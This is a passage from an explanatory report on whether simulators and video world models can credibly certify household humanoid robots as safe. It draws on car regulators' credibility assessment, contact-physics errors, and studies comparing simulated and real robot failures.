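| SafeManip (Huang and colleagues) | Rules on contact, grip, hygiene, heat and spills | Three: striking, dropping or misuse, and the beginnings of a fire or flood |
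| *ROBOSHACKLES* | Whether the policy commands any movement | Two: striking, fire or flood; it also has a "falling-risk" category |
| ASIMOV-2.0 (Jindal and colleagues) | Answers about injuries and when to step in | Two: dangerous things, failing to help |

The tests that follow a simulated chore from start to finish cover at most three of the five groups, and the most popular one covers none. None of them calculates whom a falling humanoid would land on. Failure to help is tested only through questions that ask a model to watch a video and name the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. A figure of 60 per cent would overstate SafeManip's coverage, since a rule against heating things that don't belong on a stove is only a small part of fire safety.

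### Ways to shrink the problem

The most promising response is to cover hazards instead of tasks. Huang and colleagues attach their rules to properties such as "fragile" or "raw", so that one rule applies to every object with the property. Their catalogue uses 60 properties to describe 262 kinds of object and fixture. If ten hazard properties replaced the 300 objects in the dishwasher count, the total would fall from 30 million to one million. The rules would also apply to new objects with these properties without a new test.

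Grouping objects by properties such as "fragile" works well for deciding what counts as a violation, but less well for predicting when the robot will commit one. Dropping either of two fragile wine glasses is equally bad, but a policy may grip one reliably and drop the other because its stem reflects the light. Testers would still have to try many objects with each property. Somebody also has to choose the properties. Huang and colleagues took their categories from American guidance on workplace safety and food hygiene, and none of the eight covers medicine within a child's reach. A second list from hospital records would probably add it, which is a good reason to combine the two.

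Automatic generation can produce the large number of scenes needed. RoboCasa grew from 120 kitchens to 2,500 in two years. Cui and colleagues generated videos of dangerous moments because staging them would be unsafe. Even tests on physical robots avoid real hazards. *LEASH* (2026) describes trials with silicone knives, an electric candle and phones without power.

Generated scenes still need checking. Human experts, working alongside an AI reviewer, corrected or removed 8% of Cui and colleagues' examples. The same share of 30 million cases would be 2.4 million, more than any panel could review. Generated accidents may also differ from those robots cause on their own. Kim and colleagues made many of their unsafe runs by altering safe ones, for example by opening the gripper too early. A model trained on their collection scored 27 points higher than calling every run safe when tested on similar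 runs, but only 5 points higher on runs from an actual policy. Both figures overstate the model's ability because the test used images chosen around the moment when things went wrong.

A scenario generator also can't show how often a situation occurs in real homes. It can produce a thousand kitchens with a toddler, but its designers choose what proportion of the simulated kitchens include one.

Robots in real homes could supply those frequencies. If 1X's first 10,000 robots each worked eight hours a day, they would meet a situation that arises once per million hours about 29 times a year. But that evidence would arrive too late, because the robots must be certified before they are sold. Car developers dealt with this problem by testing with trained drivers behind the wheel, and remote operators could do the same for robots. However, the system that turns such experience into improvements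 cost the car industry billions, according to Cass in Koetsier's summary.

Logs from homes are also less informative than logs from roads. A car's sensors record a crash, but a robot's cameras may record it putting the lemonade bottle in the fridge without showing who got ill after drinking from it. The illness would be linked to the robot only if the family made the connection and reported it. The first homes with robots will belong to people who can spend $20,000 on one, and these homes may have larger kitchens and fewer hazards than average. Lee argues that robots and people alter each other's behaviour, so frequencies recorded around a slow robot with a human operator may not hold for a faster one working alone.

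Limiting which chores the robot may do is the simplest response, and it removes whole categories of harm. A robot that never cooks, for example, is much less likely to start a fire. But the 30 million cases all came from one chore, so a limit that named only the chore would still allow all of them. It would also have to restrict the objects and people nearby, and the robot would need to recognise when a restricted object or person, such as a bread knife or a toddler, was present.

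## How car regulators decide whether a simulator can be believed

Even if a household humanoid is allowed to do only a few chores, some of the evidence for its safety will come from a simulator, and an assessor has to decide whether to trust that simulator. Car regulators have a procedure for this, called credibility assessment. It examines the whole toolchain: the simulation software, the models of the car and its surroundings, the input data and the people who run it. Regulators judge the car separately, because a simulator's finding that a car is safe or dangerous doesn't show whether the simulator is reliable.

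The UN rules require carmakers to show that their simulation tools are credible. The draft required the same for track and road tests, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The European Commission guidance on the EU's 2022 regulation, edited by Ciuffo and colleagues, sets out a detailed procedure. The guidance is voluntary, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since amended the 2022 regulation.

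One way to check a simulator is to run the same manoeuvre on a track and in the simulator, then compare the results. Ciuffo and colleagues consider this necessary but not sufficient, because real measurements are hard to obtain and cover a limited range of conditions. They also think it is practically impossible to set accuracy thresholds in advance for every kind of simulator. The authority therefore looks at how the manufacturer manages its simulation tools, what it uses them for, and how well it has verified and validated them.

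### Versions, people and data

The maker must archive every version of the toolchain it uses for approval. Each release needs a document stating its intended use, its simplifications and the conditions in which it has been checked against reality. If engineers change the tyre model after the track tests, those tests apply to a simulator the maker no longer uses. The guidance borrows a NASA scale that gives a release 4 points if it is nearly identical to the last one and 1 if it has a new model or major changes. A robot maker that rewrote its contact model every month would score 1 on each release.

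The guidance also covers the staff. On an older NASA scale, an engineering or science degree earns 1 point out of 4, and the top score requires extensive experience with the particular simulation. Training should include how to recognise unrealistic results. Freyer and Düser (2023), in *A study on the transformation of virtual validation methods*, explain that recognising them has become harder. One engineer used to build a simulation, run it and interpret the output. Now specialists build separate parts, others join them, and others run the combined simulation on a cluster of computers, so each person understands only one stage of the work. The results also arrive too fast for anyone to check by hand.

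The maker must be able to trace the input data to its source, including the instrument that measured it, because a model cannot be more accurate than the measurements it uses. Braking distance is inversely proportional to the friction between tyre and road, so a 5% uncertainty in friction produces about a 5% uncertainty in braking distance. Engineers can find the combined effect of several such uncertainties by running the simulation thousands of times with values drawn at random from each range. Sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs and records how much the result changes, shows which measurements are worth improving.

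Under the EU regulation, published on EUR-Lex, makers must distinguish uncertainty that more measurements can reduce, such as the friction of a particular surface, from variation that will always remain, such as a gust of wind during one stop. They must also quantify the uncertainty from their modelling assumptions, for example by comparing the results of different models. They record all this in a "simulation handbook", which they maintain for as long as they use the simulation. The authority may audit the handbook or conduct physical tests.

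### Solving the equations correctly

Verification checks that the software solves its equations correctly, while validation checks that those equations are the right ones for the intended use. A simulator can pass either check and fail the other.

Engineers can verify a braking program against a case with a known answer. A car that brakes at a constant 8 m/s² from 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) travels v²/2a, or 30.9 metres. Suppose the program moves the car forward in steps of a tenth of a second, using the speed at the start of each step. Because the car is always slowing, the program slightly overestimates the distance covered in each step and gives a total of about 32.0 metres. With steps of a hundredth of a second, the error falls from 1.1 metres to 0.11. Shrinking the step tenfold should cut this program's error tenfold, so the result suggests that the code is right and that the shorter step is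 accurate enough.

The software producer usually tests the code in general, but the carmaker has to check the numerical errors in its own simulations, because those errors depend on its models and settings. Neither check shows whether real brakes slow a car at 8 m/s².

### Comparing stopping distances

Suppose a car maker wants to test emergency braking in simulation at up to 80 km/h. Before taking any measurements, it decides that the simulated stopping distance must be within 5% of the measured average. It then stops the real car ten times at each speed and simulates the same stops. The results below are illustrative.

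| Road and speed | Measured average | Simulated | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, 40 km/h | 10.2 m | 9.9 m | 2.9% |
| Dry, 60 km/h | 21.1 m | 20.7 m | 1.9% |
| Dry, 80 km/h | 36.4 m | 35.3 m | 3.0% |
| Wet, 60 km/h | 29.5 m | 26.1 m | 11.5% |

The error is the difference between the simulated and measured distances, divided by the measured distance, the formula Ciuffo and colleagues suggest for comparing single values. The simulator passes on the dry roads and fails on the wet one.

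The maker can therefore use the simulator for stops from 40 to 80 km/h on that dry surface, with the tyres and load it tested. This range includes a stop from 70 km/h, because stopping distance changes smoothly with speed and the tests include speeds on either side. The maker can't use the simulator for a stop from 100 km/h, since the brakes get hotter and nobody has compared its results with real stops at that speed. The maker could reduce the simulated friction until the wet result came to 29.5 metres, but it would then need new wet tests, preferably at other speeds, because the simulator would have been adjusted to match the original test.

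The maker has to set the tolerance before seeing the wet result, because otherwise it might decide that 12% was close enough. Regulators don't supply a figure. After a workshop in May on virtual testing in vehicle approval, experts still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026).

Even within the tolerance, the direction of the error matters. All the simulated stops in the table are too short. If a child is standing 36 metres ahead when the car starts braking from 80 km/h, the simulated car stops with 0.7 metres to spare, while the real one, on average, hits the child at about 9 km/h. The simulator passed its validation but did not predict this crash. At this speed, a 5% tolerance allows an error of nearly 2 metres, so the maker should count any simulated stop with less than 2 metres to spare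 as a crash.

Two errors can also cancel out. If the maker had skipped verification and used time steps of a tenth of a second, each simulated stop from 80 km/h would have been 1.1 metres longer and matched the track exactly. Improving the software by shortening the step would then have removed the match.

Ciuffo and colleagues also describe statistical tests, which need care. The t-test checks whether the difference between a simulated result and the measured average is too large to be chance:

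t = (measured average − simulated value) × √N / s

N is the number of stops and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. For ten stops, a t above about 2.3 counts as a real difference at the usual 5% level. If the dry stops from 80 km/h have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, t is about 7, and the test rejects a simulator that is within its tolerance. If the wet stops vary by 5 metres because of careless testing, t is about 2.2, and the test doesn't reject a simulator that is 11.5% off. Poor measurements can therefore help a poor simulator pass. It is better to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the error and require all of it to lie within the tolerance. For the dry stops, the interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5 metres, inside the 1.8 metres allowed. The wet stops fail however much they vary, because the interval is centred on their average error, which is already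 outside the tolerance.

### Cameras are harder to validate than brakes

A car's stop can be described by a few numbers, such as distance and peak deceleration, but every camera image contains millions. Most differences between a real image and a simulated one don't matter because they don't change what the car's perception software detects, and engineers may not know in advance which ones do.

Ciuffo and colleagues sort models of radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into three levels of detail. The simplest models give the driving software a list of nearby objects taken directly from the simulated world, and may leave out hidden ones. They can't reproduce a sensor's failure to detect a pedestrian in plain view. Medium models add missed and false detections, and the effects of an object's shape and material. The most detailed models simulate the sensor's physics from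 a full 3D scene, which takes a lot of computing. Makers should use the most detailed models in tests where perception is critical.

One way to validate a sensor model is to compare its raw output with the real sensor's. The Commission gives the example of a camera that detects lane markings. Engineers first check that the simulated camera reproduces effects such as lens distortion, glare and image noise. They then compare the contrast between the marking and the road in real and simulated images, under conditions ranging from ideal to the worst in which the system must still work. Finally, they check that the detection software responds the same way to both sets of images. For a household robot, engineers might instead compare the contrast between a clear drinking glass and the worktop behind it.

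Engineers can also compare what the perception software detects instead of the raw data, for example by measuring how much the outline it draws around a pedestrian in simulation overlaps the one it draws in reality. This test is more relevant, but its result applies to only one version of the software. A flaw in the simulated images that didn't affect the old network might affect a retrained one, so the maker would have to repeat the comparison after each retraining.

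The scenery needs validation too. Zhang's *Simulation Verification & Validation*, a report for the British organisation Zenzic, describes doing this by comparing a lidar scan of a real place with its digital copy. That is practical for a test site or a mapped route, but a robot maker could scan only a small sample of its customers' homes. Zhang also found little evidence in industry or academia of how to validate a simulator, although IAMTS, an industry alliance, had already proposed a four-step method in *A Comprehensive Approach for the Validation of Virtual Testing Toolchains* (2021).

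### Putting real parts in the loop

Engineers can avoid modelling a component by connecting the real one to the simulation. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the car's actual computer receives simulated sensor data and sends its commands back to the simulator. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the complete car runs on rollers or drives around an empty track while a computer simulates the traffic. The simulation can insert virtual cars into the list of detected objects, feed artificial raw data to the perception software, or stimulate the real sensors with artificial signals, which is the only one of the three methods that tests those sensors.

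Ciuffo and colleagues suggest checking the simulator in stages, ending with the complete system. Engineers first replay a recorded drive and compare the simulated sensor data with the recording. Next, they compare the objects that the perception software detects in each. Finally, they let the automated system drive in the simulation and compare the whole run with the real one. Replay alone isn't enough, because the recording doesn't change if the car brakes earlier than it did in the real drive.

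A humanoid maker could do much the same by letting a real robot walk around a padded room while a computer adds a virtual toddler to its camera images. The robot's balance, motors and delays would be real, and no child would be at risk. But the virtual toddler could not grab the robot's leg or push against its arm. That would matter little when testing a car, but a household robot has to hand people things and cope when they bump into it.

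### How much proof a decision needs

The work needed to show that a simulation is credible depends on how the maker wants to use the results. ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, applies this rule to medical devices. The user first defines the question that the model will help answer and the model's role in answering it. The risk of relying on the model then depends on how much the decision rests on it compared with other evidence, and on how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the stronger the verification and validation must be. For example, a model that helps a company choose which heart-valve design to test on the bench needs less proof than one that replaces the bench test. The US Food and Drug Administration built its 2023 guidance on simulation in device applications around the same idea.

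Ciuffo and colleagues offer a similar grid, adapted from a NASA standard. A model's influence is "negligible" if there are ample test data from the real system in its real environment. It is "controlling" if there is no other analysis and no data from either the real system or a similar one in similar conditions. Consequences range from inconsequential to catastrophic, which includes permanent disability and death.

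A certificate for a household humanoid based only on simulation would fall at or near the worst corner of this grid. The simulation's influence would be "controlling", because the certificate would use no data from the real robot and no similar robot has a substantial record in homes. Credible results from a second, different simulator would lower the influence only one step, to "significant". The consequences would be rated at least "significant", the category for severe injury, and a fall onto a toddler could be catastrophic.

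A maker that adds real-world evidence can move some questions down the grid. It may learn from thousands of hours in employees' homes how often a robot drops a mug, so a simulation of the robot's grip would only support what the maker already knows. But if no robot fell on a child during those hours, the maker would not learn from them how badly a fall would injure a two-year-old. An assessor should therefore place each safety claim on the grid separately, because one rating for the whole robot would hide the claims that depend entirely on a model.

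The guidance also describes the strongest evidence, using a scale from 0 to 3 published in 2007. At level 3, which is for high-consequence decisions that rest on simulation, independent reviewers examine the work and someone independently reproduces the important simulations. The maker has measured the accuracy of all important results in conditions directly relevant to the intended use. The models describe the physics and need very little adjustment to fit the data.

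A world model would score 0 for its modelling approach, because the lowest level covers models that only fit data. The score reflects whether there is reason to trust the model outside the data used to fit it, which is the right concern for a robot in unfamiliar homes, even if a 0 seems harsh for scenes that are hard to write equations for. The scale also reports the lowest, average and highest scores across six categories. A simulator with 3 in five categories and 0 for validation would average 2.5, so an assessor should look at the lowest score first.

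### What the procedure takes for granted

Regulators have let simulation replace physical tests mostly for narrow functions. In 2023, makers of automated cars still relied mainly on test tracks and road driving for approval, and Freyer and Düser name electronic stability control, which helps a skidding car keep its course, as the one exception. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2024) records a later amendment, since adopted, that permits virtual testing as an alternative to physical tests of automatic emergency braking. In both cases the manoeuvre is known in advance, so engineers can list the conditions in which the simulator has to be accurate. "Household chores" is too broad a category for such a list. A maker could validate a simulation of lifting plates from a dishwasher rack, but that validation would not cover lifting a wet bath toy from the floor.

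Validation also needs a quantity that engineers can measure both in simulation and in reality, such as stopping distance or the force of a robot's elbow on a crash-test dummy. But no instrument can measure whether heart pills left on a low table are dangerous, because that depends on what people there do, so the assessor would have to validate a model of the people in the home. Freyer and Düser describe realistic human behaviour as a major challenge in simulating automated cars, whose designers mostly need to predict how people walk, cycle and drive.

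The physical test must also be repeatable. Ten stops from the same speed on the same track show how much the real result varies, and an engineer needs to know that variation to tell simulator error from chance. A laboratory could drop a humanoid onto a dummy ten times, though the drops might destroy the robot. Even if it were ethical, the laboratory could not get a toddler to run at the robot in the same way ten times.

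Learned software can also make this assessment harder. In October, GlobalAutoRegs listed a Japanese proposal to review how the UN rules apply to cars in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making. Japan's concerns include reproducibility and the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident. Figure's humanoids, which also run on learned networks, raise the same concerns. If such a robot reaches for the same mug ten times and knocks it over once, the assessor needs many more trials to find out whether the simulator reproduces the robot's failure rate.

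## How far robot simulators depart from real homes

To judge whether a simulator reproduces how often a robot knocks over a mug, an assessor has to know where the simulator is likely to go wrong. The result depends on the contact between finger and handle, the lag in the motors, the light on the mug and the movements of anyone at the table, and simulators model some of these much better than others. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that physics engines, the programs that compute motion and contact, differ mainly in how they handle contact. This matters a great deal for household robots, which do most of their work by touching things.

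### How simulators approximate contact

When a plate rests on a worktop, the two push on each other only while they touch, neither can pass through the other, and the pressing force limits the friction. A simulator has to satisfy these rules at every contact at once, hundreds of times a second, and a hand carrying a stack of plates has dozens of contacts that affect each other. According to *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026), applying the rules exactly produces a mathematical problem that solvers can't always solve. Relaxing the rules slightly guarantees a single answer that a solver can find, but it introduces errors, such as an object slipping slowly out of a firm grip or rising off a surface as it slides.

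Physics engines simplify contact in different ways. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands and simulators, PhysX and Bullet keep the rule that objects push on each other only when they touch, but simplify friction so that its strength depends on the direction of sliding. Engines that relax the rule about touching can produce a force across a small gap. *Experimental Validation of Contact Dynamics for In-Hand Manipulation* (2017) found this kind of error in MuJoCo, a widely used simulator, by comparing its results with measurements of a gripper shifting an object in its grasp. The simulated object began to slide before it reached the surface that was supposed to push it.

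*Computation*, in MuJoCo's documentation, defends soft contact on the grounds that perfectly hard contact is also an approximation, because every real material gives a little and makers usually design robot fingertips to be soft. This is a fair defence of soft contact in general, but a safety test also needs the simulated softness to match the real material's, and by default the simulated softness doesn't depend on the material.

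### A peak force that ignores the material

Suppose a robot's forearm hits someone's chest at 1 m/s. Take 3 kg for the forearm and 40 kg for the chest, the figure in ISO's specification, which gives a combined effective mass μ of 2.8 kg. With ISO's chest stiffness of 25 N/mm, the peak force is about

F = v√(kμ) = 1 × √(25,000 × 2.8) ≈ 265 N

A soft-contact simulator calculates the force differently. It lets the forearm sink into the chest by a small depth r, and then accelerates the two apart:

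a = −b·v − c·r

Here v is the speed at which the overlap is growing. For a real material, b and c would describe how it resists being squashed. In the simulator, as Genesis' *Rigid constraint model* explains for an engine that follows MuJoCo's convention, they come from a damping ratio and a time constant T, roughly the time in which the overlap should disappear. The simulator also scales the force to the masses involved, so that light and heavy bodies respond alike. With a damping ratio of 1, and leaving out minor corrections, b is 2/T and c is 1/T². The force is greatest at first touch, when r is zero:

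F = μ·b·v = 2μv / T

Newton is a simulator that can run MuJoCo's solver. Its documentation, *MuJoCo Integration*, gives a default T of 0.02 seconds when the user supplies no stiffness or damping. With that default, the predicted peak is 2 × 2.8 × 1 / 0.02 = 280 N. This is close to 265 N, but other surfaces show that the match is a coincidence.

| Impact at 1 m/s | Spring estimate | Simulator's default |
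|---|---|---|
| Forearm on padding, 5 N/mm | 120 N | 280 N |
| Forearm on chest, 25 N/mm | 265 N | 280 N |
| Forearm on a hard surface, 150 N/mm | 650 N | 280 N |
| Whole 30 kg robot on chest | 520 N | 1,090 N |

The first three rows use the same effective mass, and the last uses ISO's shortcut of half the robot's mass. The simulator predicts the same force for padding as for a surface 30 times as stiff, so it would show no benefit from adding a soft cover and would understate the force of a blow to a hard surface by more than half. Shortening T to 0.008 seconds raises the prediction for the forearm to 700 N.

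The simulated motion can still look right when the peak force is wrong, because bringing the forearm to rest takes the same total push (force multiplied by time) whether the contact lasts 5 milliseconds or 40. An engineer who checks only that the simulated arm stops where the real one does would miss the error, even though injury limits apply to peak force.

Replacing the default time constant with a measured value partly solves the problem. But the simulated force rises in proportion to the mass, while the spring estimate rises only with the square root of the mass. A time constant fitted to an empty hand will therefore overstate the force when the hand carries a heavy pan.

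### The can that flew out of the basket

Simulators also make errors in hard contact. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, investigated why simulated robots sometimes put an object in the right place and then failed the task. In one run, a robot released a can inside a basket. In a single 4-millisecond time step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres a second, although the robot wasn't touching it, and the can flew out of the basket.

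Zhou and colleagues tested a can resting in a basket in PhysX, the physics engine that also runs inside Nvidia's Isaac Sim. A fixed threshold in PhysX's collision detection causes errors with very small triangles, which are common in thin basket walls. PhysX therefore computed an overlap of about 21.5 mm between can and wall where there was none, and removed it in a single 4-millisecond step, which requires a speed of 5.4 metres a second. With no robot present, PhysX threw the can out of the basket in 91% of 300 resting positions. MuJoCo threw it out in only 5%, because its softer contacts, which make its peak forces inaccurate, remove an overlap gradually.

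Most of these errors made the robot look worse than it was. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, one policy failed 44 times, and 40 of those failures included an ejection. But 19 successful runs also included one, and when the team replayed them with the ejection slowed down, 10 failed. Sometimes an ejected can fell back into the basket and the run counted as a success. With the threshold corrected, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs, compared with 89 before. Its results on 39 other tasks hardly changed, so an average over all tasks would have mostly hidden the error.

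Zhou and colleagues also found simulated objects that stuck to an open gripper or passed through it. Their program flagged 179 of 4,800 runs on one benchmark for this fault, and 10 of the 20 flagged clips they checked by eye showed it. A safety test could miss an injury this way if, for example, a knife stuck to the robot's open hand instead of falling on someone's foot.

### Cloth, water and fingers

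Most physics simulation treats objects as rigid. *Physical AI* describes this as good enough for picking up solid objects, but cloth, cables, food and soft tissue need other models, which depend on measured material properties. A simulator can keep a towel from passing through itself even if nobody has measured how stiff or slippery the towel is. According to MuJoCo's documentation, proper simulation of fluids is beyond its scope and would be too slow. Other simulators represent liquids as particles and can show that a pan has spilled, but estimating injury would also require the water's temperature and where it landed.

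Hands are hard to simulate because small forces matter. In *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation* (2026), a robot's index finger made the same three taps in MuJoCo and on a real surface that measured force. The two force records had a root-mean-square difference of about 5.3 N, though this was only one finger and one sequence. A 5 N error is small next to a limit of 140 N for a person's chest, but a 150-gram wine glass weighs only 1.5 N, and two fingers with a friction coefficient of 0.5 can hold it by pressing with 1.5 N each. A 5 N error could determine whether the robot holds the glass, drops it or breaks it. More than half of NEO's directions of movement are in its hands, so such errors would affect much of what it does.

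### Motors and cameras

A simulated motor can follow commands more or less accurately than a real one. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, copied a real robot arm's stiffness and damping settings into a simulator, and the simulated arm missed a Coke can that the real one had picked up. They then searched for settings that made the simulated arm follow recorded movements of the real one, and the grasp succeeded. Settings found this way match the arm as it was when recorded. A household robot's joints wear, and tendons like NEO's may stretch, so a simulator fitted to a new robot could become less accurate as the robot ages. Simulations can also leave out delays, as in the BEHAVIOR runs that paused the simulated world while the model computed.

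Mismatches in camera images can matter even more than mismatches in motors. In the same study, one policy never picked up the can when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded in 29.3% of runs after the team recoloured the arm to match photographs. When the team wrapped the real arm in gift paper, this policy was again more sensitive to the change than another. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fed simulated images to a real robot moving in the real world, and concluded that visual mismatch was the main source of error in their simulator. They attribute this to subtle differences such as missing shadows between objects. Their conclusion applies to whether a robot completes tasks with rigid objects, and doesn't extend to how hard it hits someone.

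### Simulated people

*ContactRL* (2025) trained a robot arm to hand objects to a person while limiting the contact force. Its simulation represents the person's hand as a flat plane with a mass of 0.5 kg to save computing time. This may be adequate for learning to press gently on an open palm, but it cannot show whether the robot would trap a person's fingers or twist their wrist.

*A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) calibrated its simulated body against physical measurements. A real robot arm pushed on the forearm and abdomen of a medical training manikin and recorded how far the surface gave way under each force. The researchers then adjusted the simulated body until its curves matched the measurements. They reused the forearm's settings for the upper arm without checking them, did not measure how the surface recovers once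 the robot lets go, and warn that a manikin may differ from human tissue. An assessor could extend this method to a child-sized dummy, but would still need evidence that the dummy responds like a child's body.

Neither simulation reproduces how people react when a robot touches or startles them. A simulated figure can walk along a fixed path, but a real child may run towards the robot or grab its leg.

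### Three meanings of agreement

Researchers often report that a simulator agrees with reality. They may mean that it ranks policies in the same order as tests on real robots, that it predicts a policy's average success rate, or that it predicts how often the robot does something rare and harmful. A safety certificate for a household humanoid depends mostly on predicting harm, but most studies test ranking.

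Researchers usually compare simulated and real scores using Pearson's correlation coefficient r, which is 1 when plotting one set against the other gives a rising straight line. Suppose three policies succeed in 50%, 70% and 90% of real trials, and a simulator predicts 20%, 40% and 60%. Then r is 1, though every prediction is 30 points too low. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, warn that bounds on real performance can be biased if they are based on simulation alone.

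Many runs in the kitchen tests finished the chore but broke a safety rule, so even a perfect prediction of success would be little help in predicting harm.

### From copied laboratories to scanned rooms

SIMPLER, a simulator Li and colleagues built in 2024, produced an early result that encouraged the field. They copied two common laboratory set-ups, used photographs of the real rooms as backgrounds, and ran policies trained on real robots both in simulation and in reality, for about 1,500 episodes in all. On three groups of tasks (picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing drawers), the correlation between simulated and real performance (r) averaged 0.924 across six versions of robot policies. The team say they aimed to get the policies' relative performance right, not to reproduce real behaviour one for one. The six versions also ranged from one at the very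 start of its training to one fully trained, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get.

SIMPLER's earlier result did not carry over well to newer policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators using five newer policies and nine tabletop tasks, in 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The average correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.40 for SIMPLER and 0.785 for REALM, the best of the three. The real ranking was uncertain because each condition had only five real trials. Still, an assessor shouldn't accept a simulator for a new policy just because it worked for older ones.

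Jain and colleagues tried to make copying a real room into simulation easy enough to repeat for any room. Someone films the room for two to five minutes, and software reconstructs it as a cloud of small coloured discs that can be viewed from any angle, with solid surfaces for the physics. Each scene takes less than 20 minutes of a person's time. Across six scenes, with 20 real runs per policy in each, the correlation (r) between simulated and real success rates averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene. Nearly all the same policies scored 90% to 95% on an older benchmark, LIBERO, although their real performance ranged from poor to good.

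The correlation was too low to rank the policies until the team had briefly trained each one on about 350 simulated demonstrations to get it used to the simulator's images. This training took place in other rooms, but the policy tested in simulation was no longer identical to the one on the real robot. In the 2026 comparison, retraining the policies also raised REALM's average correlation from 0.785 to 0.878. Researchers choosing between policies can accept such retraining, but a certifier would need evidence that it didn't change how the robot behaves around people.

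In *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026), the person who ran the 250 real trials did not know the results of the 5,000 simulated ones, so the simulated scores couldn't influence the judgement of doubtful cases. Other studies could copy this safeguard. The real and simulated results agreed well, though the comparison covered only four versions of a single policy.

### Video models as evaluators

*RoboWorld* (2026) used a world model to repeat RoboArena, a benchmark that compares policies on real robots. Its scores for eight policies correlated with the real-robot scores at 0.989. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged the generated videos, so the evaluation needed no robot, and it took about 100 hours on one high-end chip.

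Google DeepMind ran the study that comes closest to a safety test. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin et al. (2025) adapted the company's video generator, Veo, to predict what four cameras would record as a two-armed robot moved. They used it to compare eight versions of a policy over 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked the versions accurately and predicted which changes to a scene would hurt performance most, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

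The team then added hazards to the scenes. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot in the video touched a person's hand with its gripper. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The team rebuilt both scenes with real props, and the real robot made the same mistakes. This is good evidence that a video model can reveal dangerous behaviour before anyone stages it with a real robot. But the study doesn't report how often such behaviour occurs or how many real dangers the model missed.

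Veo's runs lasted eight seconds, while Figure's robot took four minutes to unload and reload a dishwasher. Veo also simulated small objects poorly, and in one generated video a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. Jain and colleagues got worse results with Ctrl-World, an open video model that often hallucinated during contact and clearly misranked the policies.

The direction of the error also varies. Choromanski and colleagues found that predicted success was too low, while the world model in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) gave slightly higher scores than real tests did on its four tasks. An assessor therefore can't assume that one safety margin will err on the safe side for every video model.

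### When the prediction of harm failed

In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared rates of unsafe behaviour on a simulated and a real robot arm. They tested three policies on tasks that involved picking an object out of clutter or opening a drawer without knocking anything over. They ran each of 12 matched combinations of policy and conditions 30 times in simulation and 30 times on the real arm.

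The correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for completing the task without breaking a safety rule. For breaking a safety rule at all, it was 0.09, which is practically no relationship. In six comparisons where one policy had a higher violation rate than another in simulation, it also had the higher rate on the real robot in two. The kind of accident did carry over, as with one policy that opened the drawer only after knocking an object over, both in simulation and in reality.

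Some of the disagreement may be noise. A policy that breaks a rule in 20% of runs will often break it anywhere from 2 to 10 times in 30. Peng and colleagues also matched the scenes only approximately, and a human operator judged the real runs while a program judged the simulated ones. But researchers can only test whether better matching helps on violations that happen fairly often, like toppling a cup. Checking a predicted rate of one serious injury per million hours in the same way would require a real robot to injure people.

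| Study | Ranking of policies | Average success rate | Harmful failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Mostly right for six versions | Not the aim | Not tested |
| Jain and colleagues | Right overall, after extra training | Correlation only | Not tested |
| *RoboWorld* | Close match for eight policies | Correlation only | Not tested |
| Choromanski and colleagues | Right for eight versions | Predicted too low | Examples reproduced, no rate |
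| Peng and colleagues | Right for three policies | Correlation only | No relationship between the rates |

### Walking and falling

Robot simulation has worked best for walking, as Figure's balance layer shows. Part of the reason, according to *Physical AI*, is that rigid-body physics is adequate for most legged movement. A foot meets the floor, which is usually hard, in much the same way at every step, and the controller can correct a small error on the next one.

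Domain randomisation lets engineers train a controller in an inaccurate simulator. But the usual methods for estimating performance need a simulator that matches reality, as Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) point out in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*. A controller trained on varied floors may cope with a kitchen floor, but engineers can't infer from its success how slippery that floor is or how often people leave wet patches on it. Mahboob and colleagues argue that varied, inaccurate simulators could also help with evaluation if engineers combine them with real trials.

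Successful walking is therefore more evidence about the controller than about the simulator, and it is weak evidence about rare falls. By the rule of three, 100 hours of real walking without a fall show only that the robot falls less than once in 33 hours. The illustrative injury target could require no more than one fall in 33,000 hours.

Falls are harder to simulate than steps. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) adjusted three simulators to match recorded impacts. The simulators reproduced a cube landing on a table with little bounce surprisingly well, but they generally failed to reproduce bouncing. They also captured the overall motion of a two-legged robot called Cassie landing from a jump, though with limited accuracy because the model of the robot differed from the machine. A simulator this accurate might predict which way a humanoid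 topples, but the force on a child underneath depends on how the robot's padding and the child's body compress and spring back, which a simulator can represent with a time constant instead of modelling the material. Drop tests onto an instrumented dummy would be much better evidence for that force and could also help correct the simulator.

### Fitting the simulator to each home

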